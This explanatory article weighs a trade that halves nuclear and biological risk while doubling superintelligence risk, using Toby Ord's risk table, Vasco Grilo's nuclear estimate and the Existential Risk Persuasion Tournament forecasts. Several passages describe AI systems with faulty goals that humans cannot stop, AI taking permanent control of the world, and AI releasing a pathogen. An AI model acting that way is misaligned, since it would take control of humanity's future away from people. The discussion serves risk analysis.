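# Comparing reductions in nuclear and biological risk with increases in superintelligence risk

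## The question, the terms and the arithmetic

Nuclear war, pandemics and superintelligence could each kill a large part of humanity, and philosophers, forecasters and governments have tried to compare the three risks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) states that AI researchers now anticipate it. The main fear is that its makers would give it faulty goals and then be unable to stop it from pursuing them.

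Suppose a policy would halve the combined nuclear and biological risk but double the risk from superintelligence. Would it be worth adopting? The numbers are simplified, but real policies can involve the same kind of trade-off, because a measure that lowers one risk can raise another.

Building superintelligence is the most discussed example. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, but he also recommended developing superintelligence early because it "would help diminish other risks". The post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* starts from the same tension (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). A superintelligent system could be dangerous, but people could also use it to defend themselves against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and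 hostile AI. The post also gives examples outside AI. Some biological research might raise biological risk for a while and then lower it permanently, and a geoengineering project might end the danger from climate change or, if its operators botched it, cause a different catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the decision as one "between different risky trajectories", since a world that forgoes superintelligence still faces the other risks.

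The best-known public statement on these dangers does not compare their sizes. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "alongside" would fit equally well if AI were ten times as dangerous as nuclear war or a tenth as dangerous. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did make a claim about size, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but that claim is not in the sentence people signed. The signed sentence also uses the word "extinction" only for AI. It calls pandemics and nuclear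 war "societal-scale" risks, a description that covers many disasters most people would survive.

Risks are also often compared by urgency. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes nuclear war and bioterrorism as real threats but superintelligence as "uniquely pressing", because investors are paying to make AI more capable while nobody is putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses. That is a reason to worry about superintelligence soon, but it doesn't give the ratio between the risks, and whether to accept more superintelligence risk in exchange for less nuclear or biological risk depends on that ratio.

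### Terms

Absolute changes in probability are measured in percentage points, so a risk that goes from 10% to 20% has risen by ten points. A relative change compares the new figure with the old one, so the same risk has doubled. "Halving" and "doubling" are relative changes, and it is hard to judge the stakes from them without knowing the original risk. Doubling a risk of 0.01% adds 0.01 points, while doubling a risk of 10% adds 10 points, a thousand times as much.

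A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though the threshold varies between studies. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) uses "existential" only for events that can lead to extinction, but Bostrom's 2002 definition also includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The difference matters most for nuclear war. Bostrom judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, but that an all-out war between the countries with the largest arsenals might be one even if some people survived, because civilization might never recover.

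A state risk recurs for as long as a condition lasts. Nuclear war is an example, because it could happen in any year that nuclear arsenals exist. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, arises once, during a change from one condition to another, such as when people first build superintelligence.

### The break-even

Let $N$ be the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, $B$ that of a biological one and $S$ that of one from superintelligence, all for the same outcome and the same period. While the risks are small, their sum is close to the probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens. Before the trade the sum is $N + B + S$. Afterwards it is $N/2 + B/2 + 2S$. The halving has saved $(N+B)/2$ and the doubling has cost $S$, so the trade gains only if

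$$S < \frac{N+B}{2}$$

or, in words, only if the combined nuclear and biological risk is more than twice the risk from superintelligence. The value of $S$ at which the two sides are equal is the break-even.

Some invented figures show how it behaves. Put nuclear risk at 1% and biological risk at 3%, which makes the break-even 2%.

| Superintelligence risk before the trade | Sum of the three risks before | Sum afterwards | Result |
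|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4% | gains 1 point |
| 2% | 6% | 6% | breaks even |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | loses 8 points |

Knowing which risk is largest does not determine whether the trade is worthwhile. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked sudden routes to extinction by how likely he thought they were, placing nuclear holocaust above badly programmed superintelligence, and superintelligence above an engineered pathogen. Under that order, the trade could lower or raise total risk. If nuclear risk is 5%, superintelligence risk 2% and biological risk 1%, the trade lowers the total by one percentage point. If nuclear risk is 2.5% instead, the order is the same, but the trade raises the total by a quarter of a point.

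The formula needs only a small change to handle other trade-offs. A policy that eliminated nuclear and biological risk would reduce risk by $N + B$. On the invented figures, this would offset a doubling of superintelligence risk if that risk started at 4% or less.

Adding the risks overstates the danger a little, because the sum counts twice any future in which two of the catastrophes would both occur. If the risks are independent, the probability of surviving all of them is the product of the probabilities of surviving each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, explain why this product is the quantity to care about: once one existential catastrophe has happened, it matters much less whether another would have followed. The exact condition for the trade to gain is then

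$$(1-\tfrac{N}{2})(1-\tfrac{B}{2})(1-2S) > (1-N)(1-B)(1-S)$$

With nuclear risk at 1% and biological risk at 3%, the left side is $0.980075\,(1-2S)$ and the right side is $0.9603\,(1-S)$. They are equal when $S$ is about 1.98%, compared with 2% in the simple version. At $S = 10\%$, the chance of survival falls from 86.4% to 78.4%, again a loss of eight points. The break-even is slightly lower because the trade concentrates more of the danger in one risk, so the risks overlap less and there is less to subtract from their sum.

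For risks of a few per cent, the correction is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. It grows when the risks are large: with nuclear risk at 10% and biological risk at 30%, the simple break-even is 20% and the exact one is 18%. Intuition can also mislead when survival chances have to be multiplied. In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity faces two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% of 80%). In one of their experiments, 783 people divided an imaginary budget of 100 million dollars among three existential risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, which is some reason to calculate instead of relying on intuition.

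Neither version makes sense once $S$ exceeds 50%, because doubling it would give a risk above 100%. Neither therefore works for anyone who shares the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who, as Bostrom describes them, regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain. Doubling the odds instead would raise a risk of 60% (odds of three to two) to 75% (three to one), but that is a different trade with a different break-even.

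Everything so far treats the three catastrophes as equally bad. Where they are not, each needs a severity weight, a number for how bad one outcome is relative to another. Bostrom describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability; a severity weight puts scope and intensity into one figure. Writing the weights as $w_N$, $w_B$ and $w_S$, the trade gains only if

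$$S < \frac{w_N N + w_B B}{2\,w_S}$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Suppose the 1% and the 3% refer to wars and pandemics that most people survive, $S$ refers to extinction, and each survivable disaster counts as a tenth as bad as extinction. The break-even then falls from 2% to 0.2%. If each counts as a hundredth as bad, it falls to 0.02%. Justifying one weight over another is a separate and hard question. The exact version also no longer applies in its simple form, because people who survive a war can still lose everything to superintelligence, so it still matters which other catastrophes follow.

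### Assumptions behind the formula

Anyone who compares $S$ with $(N+B)/2$ assumes that the three figures refer to the same outcome and the same period, that no catastrophe is counted twice, that the risks are independent, and that the estimates deserve equal trust. Each of the published comparisons, from Toby Ord's table of existential risks to forecasting tournaments and official assessments, fits at least one of these assumptions poorly.

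Combining estimates that count different outcomes usually makes the trade look better than it is. If $N$ and $B$ come from a study that counts disasters with billions of survivors, and $S$ comes from one that counts only extinction, the unweighted break-even will be too high.

The period matters because nuclear risk is largely a state risk, which builds up over time, while superintelligence risk is plausibly a transition risk. The EA Forum post *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, and says that the total risk of a transition does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses an illustrative background extinction rate of 0.1% a year. If all of that were nuclear and biological risk, it would add up to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century,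 so the break-even for halving it would be about 0.5% and nearly 4.8% respectively. Someone who put superintelligence risk at 2% would therefore refuse the trade over a decade but accept it over a century, provided that the halving lasted the whole century.

Double counting is hard to avoid because AI may be a cause of the other catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A pandemic that began this way could count as a biological risk or an AI risk. In the earlier invented figures of 1%, 3% and 2%, one point of the biological risk and one point of the superintelligence risk could be the same event, a pathogen that somebody designs with the help of such a system. If we count it only under biology, superintelligence risk is 1%, and the trade lowers total risk by one point. If we count it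 only under superintelligence, biological risk is 2%, and the trade raises total risk by half a point.

The three risks are not independent if a single event, such as a collapse of relations between the great powers, would cause all three catastrophes. In the extreme case, the two less likely catastrophes happen only if the most likely one does, and the chance of at least one catastrophe equals the largest of the three figures. The trade that broke even would then raise that chance from 3% to 4%. A policy aimed at one risk can also change another. Hendrycks and colleagues write that destabilizing advances in AI could "raise the odds of great-power conflict", so a government that rushed towards superintelligence to reduce nuclear risk might increase that risk in the process. Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to reduce other risks, since it could help avoid wars and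 counter new bioweapons. The formula has no separate term for these side effects, so anyone using it has to include them in the figures for $N$ and $B$.

The assumption that the estimates are equally trustworthy may be the hardest to accept. Small asteroid impacts help researchers quantify the risk of large ones, as Bostrom noted in 2002, but most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. People close to the decisions gave very different figures even for nuclear war, which governments had studied for years. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two, while the mathematician John von Neumann, who chaired an American committee on strategic missiles, reportedly thought it certain. An estimate of the risk from superintelligence could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With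 an estimate of 2%, the trade on the invented figures would gain one percentage point if the true figure were 1% and lose two if it were 4%.

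## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of several dangers, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Because the estimates all cover the same kind of outcome and the same century, they can be used directly in the break-even formula. They exclude catastrophes from which humanity eventually recovers, even a nuclear war that kills billions of people.

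| Danger | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
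| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

### The evidence behind the entries

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains how he reached these numbers. For natural risks, he could use humanity's survival record. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had amounted to 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true natural risk must be far lower.

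Engineered pandemics have no such record, and Ord rates them more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because the makers of a biological weapon may be aiming at mass death. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and kill their hosts only insofar as that helps them spread. He attributes little of the risk to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more lethal or infectious in order to study it, because the result would still resemble the wild strain and would be unlikely to kill everyone. He worries more about military programmes, and about cults that might want to kill everyone but have fewer resources. These are good reasons to rate engineered pandemics as more dangerous than natural ones, but they don't show that the risk is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

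Ord calculated the AI entry by multiplying two estimates. He gave a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. He argued that humans decide what happens to orangutans because we have abilities they lack, and that a more intelligent system would take that position from us. As with pandemics, the argument may be a reason to worry, but the 20% is Ord's own estimate.

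Ord's figure for nuclear war is low partly because researchers have more to measure, including the size of arsenals and the effect of smoke on harvests. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals would cause extinction. He also had not found a solid account of how such a war could end civilization permanently.

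Ord warns against treating these numbers as objective or precise. He writes in the table's caption that they indicate the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even that surprisingly confident, because the order of magnitude is uncertain for most of these risks. It also notes that the AI entry is ambiguous. Ord writes mainly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions misuse and a gradual handover of power, and doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. The total risk from superintelligence is higher than his figure if it excludes them, and the table may count some engineered pandemics twice if it includes them.

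### Revisions since 2020

In the 2024 talk, Ord repeated his figures for nuclear war, pandemics and AI without updating them. He said that he had rounded them heavily to begin with and that "none of them have moved that far", but he did indicate the direction in which he thought the risks had moved.

Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction work, had left the field. Ord also expected stockpiles to grow. Larger stockpiles could affect his estimate more than the other changes, because his reason for a low figure applied to the arsenals of the time.

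Ord saw no clear rise or fall in the risks from pandemics and AI. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for a worse pandemic, and language models might help more people make dangerous pathogens. The leading AI systems had become language models, which learn a lot about human values from what people write and need not act as independent agents. Governments had also begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies had started racing each other to build these systems.

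In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He also argued for a moratorium on superintelligence. A median of 2038 implies a chance well above 50% that transformative AI arrives this century. If we combine that with his 2020 estimate of a 20% chance of losing control, the AI entry would be between 10% and 20%. Because this range is inferred from two interviews six years apart, the calculations below keep the published 10%.

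### The trade on Ord's figures

Ord estimates the existential risk at 0.1% from nuclear war, 3.33% from engineered pandemics and 10% from unaligned AI. Halving the first two removes 1.72 percentage points of risk and doubling the third adds 10, so total risk rises by about 8.3 points. The exact calculation gives the same result, with the chance of surviving all three dangers falling from 86.9% to 78.6%. The changes would cancel out if AI risk started at 1.7%, and Ord's estimate is nearly six times that. Even eliminating nuclear and biological risk would remove only 3.4 points.

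Halving the pandemic risk lowers it by 1.67 percentage points, and halving the nuclear risk lowers it by 0.05 points, about 3% of the combined reduction. On these figures, whether to accept more superintelligence risk for less nuclear and biological risk depends almost entirely on the estimates for AI and pandemics.

### The dispute over the nuclear entry

In February 2024, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, argued in detail that Ord had greatly overestimated the nuclear risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is equivalent to about 1 in 100,000 per year. Grilo estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at $5.93\times10^{-12}$, or about 1 in 170 billion, which is 1.7 million times lower.

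He started with the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 29% before 2050, equivalent to 1.31% per year. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, combined several other estimates into a yearly figure of just under 1% and cited a range from 0.1% to 10%.

Grilo next estimated the chance that such a war would leave the world unable to feed itself. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. He simulated a million cases, again following Metaculus in assuming a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. In the average case, about 350 of the world's 12,500 warheads go off, roughly a third of them against cities and other targets that are neither military nor industrial. The two estimates he used for how much soot each kiloton produces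 differ by a factor of 68, so he chose a distribution wide enough to cover both.

He set the threshold for global famine at 84 million tonnes of soot. Beyond that, farms could not supply 1,910 kilocalories per person per day, even if people shared food equally, ate the crops they now feed to animals and wasted nothing at home. About 4.22% of the simulated cases crossed the threshold.

The last step was the chance that a famine of this kind would kill everyone, which Grilo put at one in a million. Multiplying the three gives

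$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.5\times10^{-10}$$

per year. He then combined this with a much lower estimate, $6.36\times10^{-14}$, based on deaths in past wars and taken from his earlier post *Can a war cause human extinction*. The geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) is his final figure.

Most of the gap between Grilo's estimate and Ord's comes from the one-in-a-million step. Even if a nuclear war broke out every year and always caused a global famine, that step would keep the yearly extinction risk at one in a million, a tenth of Ord's figure. Grilo's first two steps are worrying, since together they imply a 0.055% yearly chance of a war that leaves the world short of food, or about 5% over a century if the rate stayed the same. To reach Ord's estimate from there, the chance that humanity never recovers from such a famine would have to be about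 1.8%, which is 18,000 times Grilo's figure for extinction. The remaining factor of 93 between the two estimates comes from combining the result with the estimate from past wars.

The basis for the one-in-a-million figure is weak. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given year is about one in a million. As one commenter objected, that is an average over all years, and the calculation needs the chance of extinction during a worldwide famine. Grilo replied that modern humans are normally much safer than a typical mammal and would be in a comparable position only if food ran short. This is a possible guess, but mammal lifespans don't specifically support it. He also cited the climate scientist Luke Oman, who guessed a risk of 0.001% to 0.01% for a worse case with 150 million tonnes of soot. Oman's upper figure would raise the product of the three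 steps a hundredfold. The risk over a century would then be about 1 in 180,000, still far below Ord's 1 in 1,000.

The final averaging is also open to question. A geometric mean pulls the result strongly towards the smaller number, and an ordinary average of Grilo's two estimates would be 47 times higher than his answer. Another commenter pointed out that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 0.001% must put the overall risk at 0.0001% or more. Grilo accepted the principle, but argued in a separate discussion that models with high extinction risks deserve little weight because they conflict with the record of past wars. His estimate would require that weight to be extraordinarily small. If a model puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, giving it even a one-in-a-million chance of being right puts the overall risk above Grilo's figure. Extinction from nuclear war could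 well be much less likely than 1 in 1,000 per century, but that would not justify so much confidence that such models are wrong.

### What the nuclear figures count

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Grilo's post, agreed that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction, and also considered Ord's figure too high as an estimate of that risk. But he argued that direct extinction is only a small part of the existential risk from nuclear war. A war that destroyed the current nuclear powers could wreck international cooperation, set back liberal democracy, and determine who builds powerful AI. It could also lead states to release other weapons, including hidden biological arsenals, just when defences against them had broken down. Shulman thought, for example, that a war that ruined Russia and the NATO economies and left China dominant would make a permanent dictatorship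 considerably more likely.

Ruhl treats several of these possibilities as open questions, including whether nuclear use would erode the norms against biological weapons and whether a totalitarian power would emerge afterwards. Grilo was sceptical, and said he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent AI-backed regime this century were below 1 in 100 million. He suspected that people turn to poorly understood effects once the better-understood ones look small. He also thought that anyone worried about dictatorship or AI should work on those problems directly. That may be good advice for a donor, but it doesn't affect how much risk a nuclear war would add.

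Ord's and Grilo's estimates therefore differ partly because they count different things, as Grilo acknowledged. Grilo's figure covers wars that lead to human extinction, while Ord's also covers wars after which humanity survives but never recovers. Shulman's concern includes wars that make a later catastrophe more likely, which a table like Ord's could record under pandemics or AI rather than nuclear war. One could accept Grilo's number for extinction and still think that nuclear war adds more than 1 in 1,000 to existential risk. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fragile civilization is.

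Ord has roughly estimated one of these indirect effects: according to Wiblin and colleagues, he thinks great-power war effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, at least ten times his table's figure for nuclear war. Not all of that risk would involve nuclear weapons. But suppose a full point did, that it was additional to the figures in the table, and that the policy halved it. The policy would then reduce nuclear and biological risk by 2.2 points instead of 1.7, while increasing superintelligence risk by 10.

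### Which entries can change the answer

| Change to Ord's figures | Points saved | Points lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 10 | loses 8.28 |
| Nuclear risk set to zero | 1.67 | 10 | loses 8.33 |
| Nuclear risk ten times higher | 2.17 | 10 | loses 7.83 |
| Pandemic risk three times higher | 5.05 | 10 | loses 4.95 |
| AI risk three times lower | 1.72 | 3.33 | loses 1.62 |
| Pandemic risk three times higher and AI risk three times lower | 5.05 | 3.33 | gains 1.72 |
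| AI risk of 1% | 1.72 | 1 | gains 0.72 |

If Grilo is right that the nuclear entry should be practically zero, the result changes by a twentieth of a percentage point. The result would reverse only if nuclear risk were about 1 in 6, which is Ord's total for all risks combined.

The other two entries, AI and pandemics, affect the result much more. With everything else unchanged, the trade is a net gain if AI risk is below 1.7%. Someone who accepts Ord's 50% chance of superhuman AI would then have to put the chance of losing control of it below 3.4%, compared with his 20%. If only pandemic risk changed, it would have to exceed 19.9%, six times his figure. Each of these changes is larger than his factor of three, but the result also reverses if he has underestimated pandemics and overestimated AI by a factor of about 2.4 each. The result on his figures is therefore less certain than a loss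 of eight points suggests.

*Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) challenged Ord's treatment of engineered pandemics and AI, but errors in the same direction largely cancel out. If both estimates were ten times too high, the trade would lower risk by 0.22 percentage points and raise it by one, which is still a net increase. Reversing the result would require reducing the AI estimate by a much larger factor than the pandemic estimate.

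Grilo put the yearly extinction risk from AI at 0.001%, starting from the same one-in-a-million figure for mammal species and raising it tenfold on his own judgement. Over a century that comes to about 0.1%, a hundredth of Ord's entry. With this estimate and Ord's pandemic figure, the trade would reduce total risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but this compares the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of existential catastrophe from pandemics. If we counted only extinction and used Grilo's near-zero nuclear figure, the trade would reduce risk only if engineered pandemics had more than a 1 in 500 chance of killing everyone this century.

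## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and offered them money to argue well about the answers. Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Because the thresholds and dates were the same for each danger, these estimates are better for weighing one risk against another than figures from separate studies would be.

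### Participants, rounds and rewards

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), some earned the label in a 2015 study and the rest by doing best in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. Their records come mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics, so they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100.

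The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The institute found them by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, which probably brought in many people who were already worried. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Eight of the 14 experts who specialised in biological risk were graduate students.

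*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the rounds worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate and another revision. In the last round, the teams read each other's forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

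The institute could promise prizes for accuracy on questions that ended in 2024 or 2030. The year 2100 was too far away for that, so for the later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts and earned more the closer they came. It gave further prizes for well-argued explanations. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others believe, and those beliefs may not match what will happen. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's post on AI, points out that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The superforecasters are a fairly small social group and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

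### The forecasts

The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

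Neither definition matches Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes an AI system taking permanent control of the world even if most people survive. Under the tournament's definitions, that outcome would not be extinction, and it would be a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity died within five years. The difference matters because a common argument against extinction from AI was that a hostile system would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. That is a good reason to doubt that the population would fall below 5,000, but it has no bearing on whether humanity would keep control of its future.

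These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, so the expert columns combine three groups: about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens. The pathogen figures are also weaker than the others, because nobody had to defend them to anyone. The institute feared that a debate about deadly pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so it left those questions out of the tournament and asked them in surveys before and after. The figures here come from the later survey.

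### The trade on four sets of figures

| Figures used | Points saved | Points lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.4 | 2.13 | gains 0.27 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 5.5 | 12 | loses 6.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.042 | 0.38 | loses 0.34 |
| Extinction, experts | 0.775 | 3 | loses 2.2 |

The superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts are the first published estimates in this report under which the trade, as stated, is favorable. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, whereas Ord, who counts only disasters from which humanity would never recover, puts nuclear risk at a hundredth of AI risk.

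The superforecasters also thought that AI was far more likely than nuclear war to finish the job. Their nuclear figure falls by a factor of 54 between catastrophe and extinction, but their AI figure falls by less than six. Suppose, then, that we count both kinds of disaster and make extinction $k$ times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. Subtracting the extinction figures from the catastrophe figures leaves 4.716% for nuclear and engineered catastrophes with survivors and 1.75% for AI catastrophes with survivors. The trade gains only if

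$$\frac{4.716 + 0.084k}{2} > 1.75 + 0.38k$$

which requires $k$ to be below 1.8. Anyone who thinks extinction at least twice as bad as losing a tenth of humanity would refuse the trade on these numbers, and many people would put the ratio far higher.

Even without that adjustment, a gain of 0.27 points is too small to rely on, because adding medians is only approximate. Suppose Alice puts the combined nuclear and biological risk at 2% and AI risk at 2%, Ben puts them at 6% and 4%, and Carla puts them at 10% and 1%. The medians are 6% and 2%, so the trade appears to gain a point. But by their own estimates, Alice and Ben would each lose a point, and only Carla would gain. Without the individual forecasts, we can't tell how many of the superforecasters would have accepted the trade.

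The institute also asked for the total risk from all causes, which gives a check on the size of the problem. The superforecasters' median for any catastrophe by 2100 was 9.05%, while their separate medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural pathogens, and other natural disasters add up to about 8%. The gap of about one percentage point is four times the trade's net gain. For extinction, the separate medians add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave as the total.

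Counting natural pathogens as a biological risk would make the trade slightly better. The superforecasters gave them a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than engineered pathogens, and halving this risk as well would raise the net gain to 0.77 points. If the trade halved only nuclear risk, it would save 2 points and lose 2.13. Whether the trade is a net gain on the superforecasters' figures therefore depends on their pathogen estimates, which nobody debated.

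The date matters as much. Pathogen medians for the earlier years are not available on the same definition, but nuclear weapons and AI can be compared on their own, using the catastrophe figures from Hadshar and from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk:

| Catastrophe by | Superforecasters: saved by halving nuclear risk | Superforecasters: lost by doubling AI risk | Experts: saved by halving nuclear risk | Experts: lost by doubling AI risk |
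|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2050 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 | 2.13 | 4 | 12 |

On either group's forecasts for 2030, halving nuclear risk alone would be worth doubling AI risk. The same trade would do much more harm than good on the experts' forecasts for 2050, and slightly more harm than good on the superforecasters' forecasts for 2100. In 2022, both groups saw nuclear war as a present danger and AI as mostly a later one. A policy lasting only a few years would have looked much better to them than a permanent one, provided it did not raise AI risk in later decades.

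### Sources of the disagreement

The experts' estimate of the probability of nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the cooling caused by soot from burning cities. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Participants also disagreed about which events to count when calculating a historical rate. Most took the rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity, but some counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that such choices could change the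 estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Sceptics of engineered pandemics asked why a state would want a weapon that it could not aim when it had so many others. The two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and for the use of biological weapons, but their median forecasts for extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their overall estimates with the particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If so, some events may be counted in both the AI row and the pathogen row. But even if the experts' whole 3% catastrophe figure for pathogens were also part of their 12% for AI, and we counted it only under biology, AI risk would be 9% and the trade would still lose 3.5 points.

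The dispute over AI was partly about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive. Doubters cited the field's long record of missed predictions and thought progress would need new breakthroughs. Believers pointed to the speed of recent gains. After the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Agreeing that AGI would arrive by 2070 would thus have narrowed the gap between the groups from a factor of nine to a factor of six, so most of the gap came from disagreement about what AGI would do.

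The institute did not ask the same conditional question about catastrophe. If the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for catastrophe rose in the same proportion as their extinction estimate, it would reach about 9.5%, and the trade would lose seven percentage points instead of gaining 0.27. The superforecasters narrowly accept the trade because they doubt that AGI is coming soon.

### How little persuasion changed

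Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence and updating as probability theory requires, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, with little fear of being embarrassed by a result decades away. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

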